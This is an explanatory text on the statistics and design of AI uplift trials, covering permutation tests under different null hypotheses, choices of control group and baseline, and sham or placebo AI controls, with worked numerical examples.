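### When plain shuffling fails for the average

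A permutation test that uses the difference in averages can produce too many false positives if researchers treat it as a test of the weak null. This happens when the groups differ in both size and spread.

Suppose the AI group has n₁ people whose scores have variance s₁, and the control group has n₀ people whose scores have variance s₀. If the participants are a random sample from a large population, the true variance of the difference in averages is

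s₁/n₁ + s₀/n₀.

Shuffling mixes the two sets of scores. When the averages are equal, each shuffled group has a variance of about (n₁s₁ + n₀s₀) ÷ (n₁ + n₀), and multiplying this by (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) gives the variance of the shuffled differences:

s₁/n₀ + s₀/n₁.

Each variance is now divided by the size of the other group. The two formulas differ unless the groups have the same size or the same variance.

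In an invented trial, only 20 of 100 people get AI access because it is expensive. The AI has no average effect, but it spreads the scores out, so their variance is s₁ = 4 with AI and s₀ = 1 without it. The true variance of the difference in mean scores is 4/20 + 1/80 = 0.2125. Shuffling the group labels gives 4/80 + 1/20 = 0.1, so the null distribution is too narrow, with a standard deviation √(0.1 ÷ 0.2125) = 0.69 times the true one.

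At an alpha of 0.05, the one-sided threshold of 1.645 standard deviations is only 1.645 × 0.69 = 1.13 true standard deviations above zero, and chance alone produces a result above it about 13% of the time. For a two-sided test, the false-positive rate is about 18%. A bigger trial doesn't lower these rates if the groups stay in the same proportion. With 200 people in the AI group and 800 in the control group, the one-sided rate is still about 13%.

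These rates apply when the weak null is about the population the participants came from. If it is about only the 100 participants, the true variance is smaller by the variance of the individual effects divided by N, according to Wu and Ding's formula. The one-sided false-positive rate is then between about 7% and 12%, depending on how strongly people's scores with the AI correlate with their scores without it.

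The error goes in the other direction when the larger group has the more varied scores. If 80 people have the AI and 20 do not, with the same variances as before, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.8%, so the test is too conservative and will miss real effects. This probably applies to the junior patent lawyers, since the AI group was larger and its scores were more spread out.

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by making the groups equal in size. The problem also largely disappears for pass-or-fail outcomes, because the variance depends only on the success rate, which is the same in both groups under the weak null. The trial by Hong and colleagues had both protections, since its groups were almost equal in size and its main outcome was pass-or-fail.

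### Dividing by the standard error

For trials with unequal groups and varied scores, statisticians recommend a studentised permutation test. Its test statistic is the difference in averages divided by an estimate of its standard error:

t = (AI average − control average) ÷ √(ŝ₁/n₁ + ŝ₀/n₀),

where ŝ₁ and ŝ₀ are the variances of the scores in the two groups. After each shuffle, the researchers recalculate the averages and both variances from the new groups and work out t again.

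Recalculating the standard error for each shuffle corrects the mismatch. In the trial with 20 and 80 people, the real difference typically varies by about 0.46 and the shuffled differences by about 0.32. Dividing each difference by its own standard error makes the typical variation about 1 for both. If the AI group's average were 0.6 points higher, the plain test would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 and the studentised test about 0.10, so only the plain test's result would be statistically significant.

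Neuhaus used this approach in 1993, and Chung and Romano did so in 2013, for results that are independent random draws. Wu and Ding extended it to experiments in which the participants are fixed and only the assignment is random. They prove two guarantees:

- If the sharp null is true, the false-positive rate is at most alpha in a trial of any size.
- If only the weak null is true, the rate is at most alpha in large trials. In small ones it can be higher.

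The guarantee for large trials also requires that a few extreme scores don't dominate the variance. In trials with fixed participants, the test is usually somewhat conservative, because the estimated standard error doesn't subtract a term for the variance of the individual effects, which no trial can measure directly.

A conventional t-test for groups with unequal variances uses the same ratio but compares it with a standard curve instead of with ratios from shuffled data. The curve can be a very poor approximation. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2018) gives an example with skewed scores and groups of 1,000 and 30, where a t-test at the 0.01 level falsely declares a difference more than 10% of the time. The studentised permutation test relies on a similar approximation for the weak null, but it stays exact if the AI has no effect on anyone.

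Wu and Ding adapt this approach to trials that randomise within strata or by cluster. In *Don't Drop the Singletons*, Heß and Schmidt (2026) adapt it to paired trials in which some people drop out. Analysts often discard participants whose partners have left. If 20% of the people in a trial of 100 pairs drop out independently, about 160 remain, but about 32 of them no longer have a partner. Heß and Schmidt show how to keep those 32 in the analysis, provided that dropping out is unrelated to both the AI and how well people would have done. This condition fails if people leave because the AI frustrates them.

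### The bounded null

Researchers who reject the sharp null can conclude that the AI changed someone's result. Caughey and colleagues show that they can often conclude more. Their bounded null states that no participant gains more than a stated amount, c:

τᵢ ≤ c for every participant.

With c = 0, the hypothesis is that the AI helped nobody, though it may have harmed some people. Caughey and colleagues prove that a one-sided permutation test of the sharp null is also valid for this broader hypothesis, as long as the test statistic never falls when a treated person's result rises or an untreated person's result falls. The difference in averages meets this condition.

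They illustrate the reason with an example of 16 people, eight of them treated, where the treated group's average result is 1.13 higher. The p-value is 0.040 if the treatment affected nobody, 0.027 if it lowered two people's results by different amounts and left the other 14 unchanged, and 0.002 if it lowered everyone's result by 1. A good result for the treated group is more surprising under a hypothesis that assumes more harm, so "no effect on anyone" gives the largest p-value of all the hypotheses in which nobody gains. Rejecting it means rejecting all of them.

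The 13% false-positive rate in the trial with 20 and 80 people applies to the conclusion that the AI raised the average. If the researchers conclude only that the AI helped at least one participant, those results are not errors, because effects that vary and average zero must include some gains.

The studentised test lacks this guarantee. If one person in the AI group does extremely well, the standard error can rise by a larger proportion than the difference in averages, which lowers t. Researchers therefore need the plain difference for an exact test of the bounded null and the studentised difference for an approximate test of the weak null. They should choose their main hypothesis before they see the results.

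Other statistics are more sensitive to large gains by a few people. Caughey and colleagues use Stephenson rank statistics, which give the most weight to the highest scores, and show that they can detect positive effects even when the average effect is negative. These statistics might suit a trial in which an assistant helps a few people a lot and slows down everyone else.

### Confidence intervals from repeated tests

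Researchers can also subtract an assumed effect from the AI group's scores and run the permutation test again, as in the earlier example with pairs. Repeating this for a range of assumed effects, a method called test inversion, gives a confidence interval.

Suppose four people with the AI score 62, 71, 75 and 80, and four without it score 50, 55, 58 and 66. The difference in averages is 14.75 points, and there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight people get the AI. The table shows the one-sided p-values for several assumed effects.

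| Assumed effect on everyone (points) | Assignments at least as favourable to the AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 3 of 70 | 0.043 |
| 4.5 | 4 of 70 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 14 of 70 | 0.200 |

The test rejects every effect below 4.5 points at the 0.05 level, so the one-sided 95% interval is 4.5 points or more. Tests in the other direction reject every effect above 25 points. The two limits form a 90% interval from 4.5 to 25, because each has a 5% risk of error. The interval is wide because the trial has only eight people, but it doesn't depend on a bell curve or any other assumption about how the scores are distributed.

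It assumes that the AI adds the same number of points to everyone's score, which is unlikely if good answers help some people and wrong answers mislead others. With the bounded null, the lower limit can be interpreted without that assumption. We can be 95% confident that at least one participant gained 4.5 points or more, but the average gain could be smaller. To get an interval for the average, researchers can run the studentised test for each assumed effect, though the interval's coverage is guaranteed only in large trials.

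### Choosing a null hypothesis

| Null hypothesis | Question it answers | Control of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Did the AI change anyone's result? | Exact in any size of trial |
| Weak | Did the AI change the average result? | Approximate, in large trials, with a studentised test |
| Bounded | Did anyone gain more than a stated amount? | Exact in any size of trial, with a suitable one-sided test |

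The main argument for using the sharp null by default is that its test relies only on random assignment, so it works even with ten participants. Critics reply that nobody believes the hypothesis. The statistician Jerzy Neyman called such hypotheses "uninteresting and academic", and Caughey and colleagues cite Andrew Gelman for a similar objection to Fisher's exact test. An assistant that people use for weeks will almost certainly change someone's score by a point or two, so rejecting the sharp null may reveal little. The objection is weaker for pass-or-fail outcomes, since an assistant could change how everyone works without changing whether anyone passes. Some statisticians defend the test as a first check on whether there is any effect to study.

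Most decision-makers ask whether giving people the AI would raise their success overall, and the weak null matches that question. It allows for effects that differ between people and corresponds directly to the estimated uplift. However, the test is only approximate in small trials, and the average effect can be zero even when some people gain a lot and others lose a lot.

The bounded null is more believable than the sharp null and keeps the exact guarantee. Researchers can also set the amount c to the smallest gain that would matter. The bounded null suits a trial of a dangerous task, where one more person's success could matter even if the average barely changed. But rejecting it doesn't show who gained or how many people did, and one participant's gain is often too little to justify a decision about thousands of users.

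Testing the weak null with a studentised permutation test is a sensible default for most uplift trials, because the test is still exact for the sharp null. In a trial with only a handful of people per group, claims are more reliable if researchers limit them to the sharp or bounded null.

The choice also depends on who will use the result. A law firm that wants to know whether AI access would improve its junior lawyers' unaided work on average needs to test the average effect. A partner responsible for their training might worry more about the juniors who got worse, and could test the bounded null in the other direction, which is that the AI lowered nobody's score.

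## What the control group may use

A permutation test takes the control group's results as given, but those results depend on what the researchers let the control group use. An assistant that shows a large uplift over people working from memory may show little over people who already have good software.

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the US research organisation RAND, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Control groups had only basic internet search or other non-AI tools in some studies, and human experts or alternative software in others. One practitioner gave the example of Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial of Copilot usually measures what it adds to autocomplete, which is less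 than it would add to a plain text editor.

The interviews are better evidence of which control conditions exist than of how common each is. The team approached 53 people, often on the recommendation of earlier interviewees, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked at an AI company.

### Five control conditions

The table below uses invented numbers for a task on which half of the AI group succeeds.

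| Control group may use | Question the trial answers | Control success | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | What does AI add to people's own knowledge? | 10% | +40 |
| Internet without AI | What does AI add to searching? | 25% | +25 |
| Ordinary software for the job | What does AI add to the usual tools? | 35% | +15 |
| An older AI model | What does the new model add to the old one? | 42% | +8 |
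| A human expert's help | Can AI replace an expert adviser? | 55% | −5 |

The AI group performs identically in every row. The order is typical but not guaranteed. For example, if an older model often misled its users, they might do worse than people with only the internet, and the new model's measured uplift would be larger against the old model than against the internet alone.

A control group with no tools usually gives the largest estimate of uplift. This baseline suits a closed-book exam, but it tends to exaggerate the practical benefit of AI because most people can consult something at work or at home. If the task is so hard that nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio of the two groups' success rates is undefined.

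Trials of dangerous tasks often give the control group internet access but no AI, because the main worry is that AI gives people help they could not easily find for themselves. Someone who can't find an answer in twenty minutes may find it in a day, so a short time limit can make the AI look more useful than it would be to a patient person. The estimate of uplift can be too low if someone has posted the test's answers online.

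Ordinary software is the natural comparison for an employer deciding whether to buy an AI tool. In the trial with patent lawyers, for instance, the control group used its usual legal tools. The estimated uplift is usually smaller than with an internet-only control, and it is harder to apply elsewhere because "usual tools" differ between firms and may include AI.

Comparing a new AI model with an older one helps people decide whether to upgrade. The difference is usually small, so the trial has to be large. For 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, researchers would need about 60 people per group to detect the table's 25-point uplift and about 600 per group to detect the 8-point uplift.

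Human experts are the most demanding comparison, and the estimated uplift can easily be negative even when the AI is very useful. The estimate also depends heavily on which experts the researchers hire and how much time each participant gets with them.

When the control group gets help from an expert, the AI usually replaces that help. In most other trials, participants get the AI in addition to everything the control group has. If the groups do equally well, the AI was as good as the expert on average in the first design, but added nothing to people's usual software in the second. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that people typically use LLMs alongside the tools they already have, so adding the AI is usually the more realistic design.

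### Novices against the internet, experts and the model alone

The choice of comparison made a large difference in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Scale AI, an AI data company, ran the trial with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. People with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of questions. The control group could use the internet and other sources, but not LLMs. The AI group had various models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus a Google research tool that it could use once an hour.

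The time limits were generous, from 90 minutes for a question in the shorter sets to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants recorded their best guess every half hour and could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last guess. The trial was therefore a fairer test of internet searching than a short one would have been.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so if p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, the odds ratio is

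[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)].

The trial's adjusted success rates were about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the AI group succeeded about three and a half times as often. If the success rate without AI is 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27% with AI. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of success rates grows when success is more common. On one set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the AI group scored 41.3% and the control group 10.4%. The ratio of those scores is about 4, but the odds ratio is about 6.

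Much of the headline figure comes from the ten participants who alternated between working with and without AI, because they answered all the questions in six of the eight sets. Alternating keeps skill roughly balanced but is weaker than random assignment.

The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the longest task, the control group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups received a published paper that contained much of what they needed for this task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to read rather than search for information, which left the AI less to add. That is plausible, since anything researchers give both groups becomes part of the control condition. But only about 15 people did the task, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

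The team also collected scores from experts, who could use the internet but not LLMs, and from AI models working without a human. The table below compares the AI group's 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with each of these.

| Compared with | Score | Lead of novices with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | 10.4% | +30.9 |
| Experts with internet only | 31.0% | +10.3 |
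| AI models alone, on average | 41.1% | +0.2 |

The first row alone suggests that AI transforms what novices can do. The second suggests that novices with AI now outperform specialists, and the third that the human contributed almost nothing. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, however, novices with AI did worse than experts, scoring 25.3% compared with 32.5% for experts and 49.2% for models alone.

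Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available, but the comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. Expertise also wasn't randomly assigned, so the expert scores are a useful reference point but not a control group. Giving the experts the same time limit would make the comparison fairer, and a trial could also include experts with AI to test whether AI narrows the gap between experts and novices.

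The models' scores help show how much of the available assistance the novices used. On most sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices with AI access. According to Zhang and colleagues, this may be partly because participants did not always rely on the models when they should have. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its output, which is normally sensible but can lead a novice to reject a correct answer.

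The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, the trial used only 18 of those questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data on them early because a few participants had found questions from the set online.

A model's score alone cannot replace an uplift trial, because it does not show what people would have achieved without AI. But it can suggest how much uplift might grow as people learn to use the tools. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. In the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 24 points higher than novices with AI, so the novices had plenty of room to improve.

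### When search engines include AI

Researchers could once create an internet-only control group by forbidding chatbots. Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many search results, so people can get help from an LLM without meaning to. Zhang and colleagues had their control group search through Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without the summary.

This removes the most obvious source of AI help, but only if participants remember to use the tab. The links may still lead to pages that an LLM wrote, and browsers and word processors increasingly have assistants built in. The boundary also depends partly on what people call AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that people stop calling some tools AI once they are used to them. "Internet only" is therefore too vague to describe a control condition. Researchers need to list the search engine,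 its settings, the software on each computer and the features they turned off.

Researchers also need to decide whether the control group may see AI summaries in search results. Suppose 40% of an AI group succeed, compared with 20% of people who see only links and 28% of people who use ordinary search with AI summaries. The uplift is 20 points over links alone and 12 points over ordinary search. Someone who wants to know how much LLMs have changed what novices can do should use the 20-point figure, because the 12-point figure leaves out the 8 points that AI summaries add to the control group's success rate. An employer considering a chatbot subscription for staff who already see AI summaries every day should use the 12-point figure.

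Keeping AI out of the control group usually makes a trial less realistic. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups and network blocks like those Hong and colleagues used. Such measures are easiest to enforce in a supervised room. People doing real work use their own devices at home, talk to colleagues and return to a problem over several weeks. A trial that allows this better reflects ordinary use but makes it easier for the control group to get AI help.

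Blocking also takes away a tool that many participants now rely on. A student who has used a chatbot for every assignment since starting university may be worse at searching than a similar student was in 2021. If so, the trial would overestimate how much AI has improved on what people could do before it existed, but it would still correctly estimate what today's students would lose without AI. Researchers can ask participants about their AI use before randomisation and compare the uplift for regular and occasional users. They can also give everyone practice in ordinary web search, though this makes the control group stronger than typical people without AI.

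### Baselines that move and baselines with a date

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition within a single trial from the baseline that links several trials. The distinction matters when AI developers run a new trial for each model, because they must choose whether to compare every model with the same reference point or with whatever tools people have at the time.

One practitioner warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which a reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices how far it has moved in total. The invented figures below show how this could happen if researchers compared each year's new model with the previous best tool.

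| Year | Success with the newest tool | Uplift over previous tool (points) | Uplift over 2021 tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | 16% | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 22% | 6 | 12 |
| 2025 | 28% | 6 | 18 |
| 2026 | 34% | 6 | 24 |

If a developer acts only when uplift exceeds 10 points, no model in the table triggers action when measured against the moving baseline, but the 2024 model does when measured against the 2021 tools. Ratios can be even more misleading. Each model multiplies its predecessor's success by 1.6, 1.38, 1.27 and then 1.21, so progress appears to be slowing, although success has more than tripled overall.

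In principle, researchers could add up the yearly differences to recover the total. This works only if every trial uses similar people and the same tasks, and if each control group uses exactly the tool that the previous trial tested. The errors also accumulate. If the four estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their sum is

√(4 × 5²) = 10 points,

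and the 95% interval for the 24-point total runs from about 4 to 44. A single trial that compared the 2026 model directly with 2021 tools, with the same standard error of 5 points, would give an interval from about 14 to 34.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, sets a fixed date for its baseline in biology. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT was released the following year, and even a chatbot from 2024 would not be added to the baseline for a later model, however many people already used it.

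The framework's other thresholds use different reference points. The "High" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. A baseline with a fixed date can still include AI, since researchers at an AI company already had AI coding tools in 2024. The "High" threshold for cybersecurity has no date. It refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyber operations, but does not specify whether a bottleneck that an earlier model removed still counts.

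OpenAI may soon change these definitions. It announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The existing framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 update.

### The case for each, and for reporting both

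A fixed-date baseline shows a large change even when it happens in small steps. It also makes results from different years easier to compare, and it prevents developers from using one another's releases as an excuse. With a current baseline, a company can argue that its model adds little to what a competitor has already released, and the competitor can argue the same about its next model. Each claim may be true even as the models together make a dangerous task much easier.

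However, a fixed baseline is hard to implement and gets harder every year. Researchers can block LLMs, but the rest of the internet has changed since 2021, and so have the people who use it. Date filters and archived pages recreate only part of what someone could have found then. If the control group instead uses today's internet without AI, newer papers and tutorials may help it and make the uplift look smaller than it would against the real 2021 tools. Participants' declining search skills might have the opposite effect. Researchers could avoid recreating the old internet by reusing a control group's scores from an old trial, but they would lose the benefits of randomisation.

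Once widely available models exceed a fixed threshold, nearly every new model will too, so exceeding it is little help in judging whether a particular release makes matters worse. A decision-maker who can withhold only one model needs to know what people would use instead.

A current baseline answers that question. It is also easier to set up, because the control group uses existing tools and can work more or less as usual. But the result soon goes out of date, because the release of a competing model or the withdrawal of an old one can change the uplift even if the model under test stays the same. Developers should therefore report exactly which models the control group used and on what dates.

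One trial can provide both comparisons if it has three randomised groups, one with no AI, one with the best AI already available and one with the new model. The two parts then add up:

uplift over no AI = (current AI − no AI) + (new model − current AI).

If success rates were 20% with no AI, 45% with existing AI and 50% with the new model, the total uplift would be 30 percentage points, with 25 from existing AI and 5 from the new model. Reporting only the total would greatly overstate the new model's effect, but leaving the total out would hide the effect of existing AI. The no-AI group only approximates a 2021 baseline, but comparing against it likewise counts earlier AI progress as uplift.

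Adding a third group without recruiting more people makes each comparison less precise. If researchers divide 240 people into three groups of 80 instead of two groups of 120, the standard error rises by about 22%. Keeping the original precision would take 360 people, which is still fewer than the 480 needed for two separate trials, because the new model's group is used in both comparisons.

When researchers can't run three groups, they should choose which comparison to randomise based on the decision the trial will inform. A developer deciding whether to release one more model most needs a control group with current AI, while a government tracking how AI has changed a risk over several years needs one without AI. In either case, researchers can estimate the missing comparison from other evidence, as long as they state that the estimate doesn't come from the trial's own randomisation. Paskov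 and colleagues' interviewees suggested that the field could make the choice easier by agreeing on standard control conditions for common settings, such as academic research or professional services, so that separate trials would at least have the same starting point.

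## Sham and mismatched AI help as a control

In a drug trial, the control group can take a placebo, so participants don't know whether they are getting the drug. Participants in an uplift trial nearly always know whether they have the AI, and the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that hiding this was often infeasible. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from what people believe about AI. Participants who think they have powerful help may persist longer or take more risks, while those who learn they won't have it may become discouraged. The AI group may also spend more time on the task because it has more to read.

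These beliefs can be far from the truth. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the control group predicted that AI would add 25.5 percentage points to their own test scores, but the estimated effect was 3.9 points. Students in the AI group, most of whom had already used AI in the first session, predicted 3.0 points. Two randomised groups can therefore hold very different expectations, though this result doesn't show that expectations change scores.

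Researchers can give some participants sham assistance, which looks like the AI's help but lacks its useful content. This helps separate the effect of believing one has AI help from the effect of the content itself. According to *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale*, a placebo should ideally be indistinguishable from the real treatment but lack its active ingredient. That is difficult with a chatbot because its active ingredient is the text participants read.

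### Five designs and their null hypotheses

| Design | Comparison group | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive assistant presented as AI | No AI | Believing that an AI is helping does not change success |
| Mismatched replies | Real AI | Replies are no more helpful when they answer the participant's own question |
| Content-free replies | Real AI | The information in the replies adds nothing to the experience of getting a reply |
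| Deliberately weak model | Real AI | The model under test helps no more than the weak one |
| Real help described as coming from another source | The same help, described as AI | The description does not change how much the help improves success |

An inactive assistant is the easiest sham to build. Researchers tell participants that an AI is working in the background, perhaps by adjusting the difficulty of the task, and display signs of activity, but the software does nothing. The sham works only for AI that people don't expect to talk to.

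A sham chatbot has to answer. For mismatched assistance, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Save the real AI's replies to earlier participants, along with the question and the point in the conversation.
2. When someone in the sham group sends a message, choose a saved reply to a different question from a similar point in a conversation.
3. Show it with the same layout and delay as a real reply.
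4. Ask graders to check a sample of the replies, in case some of them happened to be useful.

Mismatched replies come from the same model as the real ones, so they have the same tone, length and polish. But a participant who asks a follow-up question will get another reply that ignores it, and may notice within a few messages that the replies don't respond to what they write.

A content-free reply can at least refer to the participant's question. It might restate the question, say that several factors matter and suggest working through them carefully. Such replies are less likely to mislead people, but they may not be inert, since a reminder to work carefully could help.

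Using a deliberately weak model as the control avoids the need for deception. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents that help people prepare for a medical appointment, which was offered to 5,960 US adults. The control group used a chatbot with minimal instructions, so everyone had an AI. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, but about equally safe and appropriate. Like a comparison with an older model, the trial measures only what the agents add to an ordinary chatbot, not how much they help compared with no AI.

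The last design keeps the help the same and changes its label. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gave two groups identical advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. It told one group that the advice came from a person and the other that it came from an AI, and told both that the source was 80% accurate. Relabelling is much easier with a written message than with a conversation. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), people who read a single message did not know beforehand whether experts or an AI had written it, but the researchers told the chatbot group they would be talking to an AI.

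### Experiments on the placebo effect of AI

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of study. Placebo studies compare a sham with nothing to measure the effect of belief, while placebo-controlled studies compare a sham with a working system to try to remove that effect. The paper's literature search found 27 relevant publications on human-computer interaction, only four of which used a placebo control.

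They also ran two placebo studies with word puzzles. In the first, they told some participants that software would adjust the difficulty according to their errors, and others that an AI would do so by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. A control group expected no adjustment. All three groups solved the same 20 puzzles. The second study tested each person both with and without the sham AI. People expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it, but their success rates were almost identical.

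The second experiment could still have missed a modest effect, because the reported t statistic implies a 95% interval from about −5 to 6 percentage points. Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the sham tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28), and they treat this as partial support for an effect on performance. But practice could produce the same pattern. Someone who felt they were improving might expect more from the second session and do better in it, whether or not it was the AI session.

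*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did report an effect on performance. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen, with a sham AI supposedly switched on for half of the trials. With the AI "on", they were slightly more accurate and responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 with it "off". The researchers had told about half of the participants that the AI made people perform worse, but even they expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, all 90 participants read the negative description, and they again expected the AI to improve their overall performance.

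The evidence for the speed effect is weaker than it looks. Kloft and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 responses with a model that allowed for differences in people's general speed but assumed that the AI label affected everyone equally. Their standardised effect size, which compares each person's two average speeds, was only 0.12. With 58 people, that gives a t statistic of about 0.12 × √58 = 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.36, so the difference could easily be due to chance when each person counts as a single unit.

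In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 participants an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was improving its movements for some of the tasks. In one condition, participants rested a hand on a fake sensor. Average expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed, errors and perceived workload did not change significantly. Some participants still described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster in interviews.

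| Experiment | People analysed | Measure | Told no AI | Told AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 | Puzzles solved | 70.6% | 71.1% (errors), 67.6% (webcam) |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 | Puzzles solved | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Letters identified | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| von Felten and colleagues | 27 | Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% (software), 9.0% (sensor) |

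Believing that an AI is helping them seems to raise people's expectations fairly reliably, but there is little sign that it improves their performance on short tasks. None of these experiments used a chatbot, though. Expectations could matter more over several weeks of difficult work, when people have to decide whether to keep trying.

Attitudes may be easier to change than performance. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a mock nutrition app with no explanations, real explanations or "placebic" ones, which sound like reasons but carry no information (e.g. "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm"). Placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. When the app recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad, nobody in the group without explanations chose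 it, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups.

Eiband and colleagues suggest using placebic explanations as a baseline, so that researchers can attribute any further effect of real explanations to their content. But a difference of four out of ten versus zero out of ten is weak evidence (two-sided p = 0.087, Fisher's exact test). The placebic text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, which gave participants a reason to choose it.

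Even effects on attitudes can shrink in later studies. *The Illusion of Control* reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. A sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 people and estimated that having a slider raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points. Only 28% of the people who had the sham slider used it.

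Hsu and colleagues also checked whether the sham was inert. The fake slider showed posts in random order, and people might enjoy the variety, so the researchers gave another group a random feed with no slider. They found little sign that the random order itself increased satisfaction. An uplift trial with mismatched replies needs a similar check, because irrelevant answers are more likely than a reordered feed to have effects of their own.

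### Dividing uplift into expectation and content

Suppose a trial randomises people to no AI, sham help or real help, and their success rates are 30%, 36% and 48% (invented numbers). The total uplift is 18 percentage points, which the sham group divides into two parts:

real − none = (sham − none) + (real − sham)

18 = 6 + 12.

The 6 points are the effect of believing one has AI, and the 12 points are the effect of the AI's content. This holds only if the sham creates the same expectations as the real AI, takes the same time, and neither helps nor harms through its content.

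Estimating the expectation and content effects separately takes many more people than estimating the total effect. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the total effect runs from about 5 to 31 points, which excludes zero. The intervals for expectation (−7 to 19) and content (−2 to 26) both include zero, so neither effect is statistically significant. For 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, researchers would need about 260 people per group to detect the content effect and about 960 per group to detect the expectation effect.

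The division may also depend on which part is added first. A fourth group could receive the AI's real answers, described as notes from a reference book. Suppose 40% of that group succeed.

| | Not described as AI | Described as AI |
|---|---|---|
| No useful content | 30% | 36% |
| Useful content | 40% | 48% |

Describing the help as AI adds 6 points when it has no useful content and 8 points when it does, perhaps because people who trust the source read good answers more closely. The total of 18 points can therefore be split as 6 + 12 or 8 + 10, and neither split is more correct. Researchers would not notice this with only three groups. People also have expectations about reference books, so even the fourth group only approximates the effect of content without belief.

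### When the sham misleads people or gives itself away

Now suppose the sham group gets mismatched replies, and some people act on them. A confident answer to a different question sends them down the wrong path, and the group's success rate falls from 36% to 22%. The same calculation gives

18 = (22 − 30) + (48 − 22) = −8 + 26.

The AI's content now appears to add 26 points instead of 12, although the real AI is no better. The extra 14 points are the harm done by the bad replies. Expectation appears to lower success by 8 points, when it actually raises success by 6. The total effect is still 18 points because it doesn't depend on the sham group.

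Novices are probably the most easily misled by sham or mismatched AI help. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they had little prior knowledge. Many uplift trials deliberately recruit novices.

Participants with more knowledge create the opposite problem, because they notice that the answers are bad. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Participants who lose faith in a sham assistant no longer have the expectations it was meant to create. If everyone lost faith immediately and worked as if they had no AI, their success rate would be 30%, and the whole 18-point uplift would appear to come from content.

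Trials of psychedelic drugs have a similar difficulty, because the drug's effects reveal who took it. *Therapeutic Use of LSD in Psychiatry*, a review, describes a trial that used a stimulant as the placebo. In 19 of 20 cases, the therapist correctly guessed which drug the patient had received.

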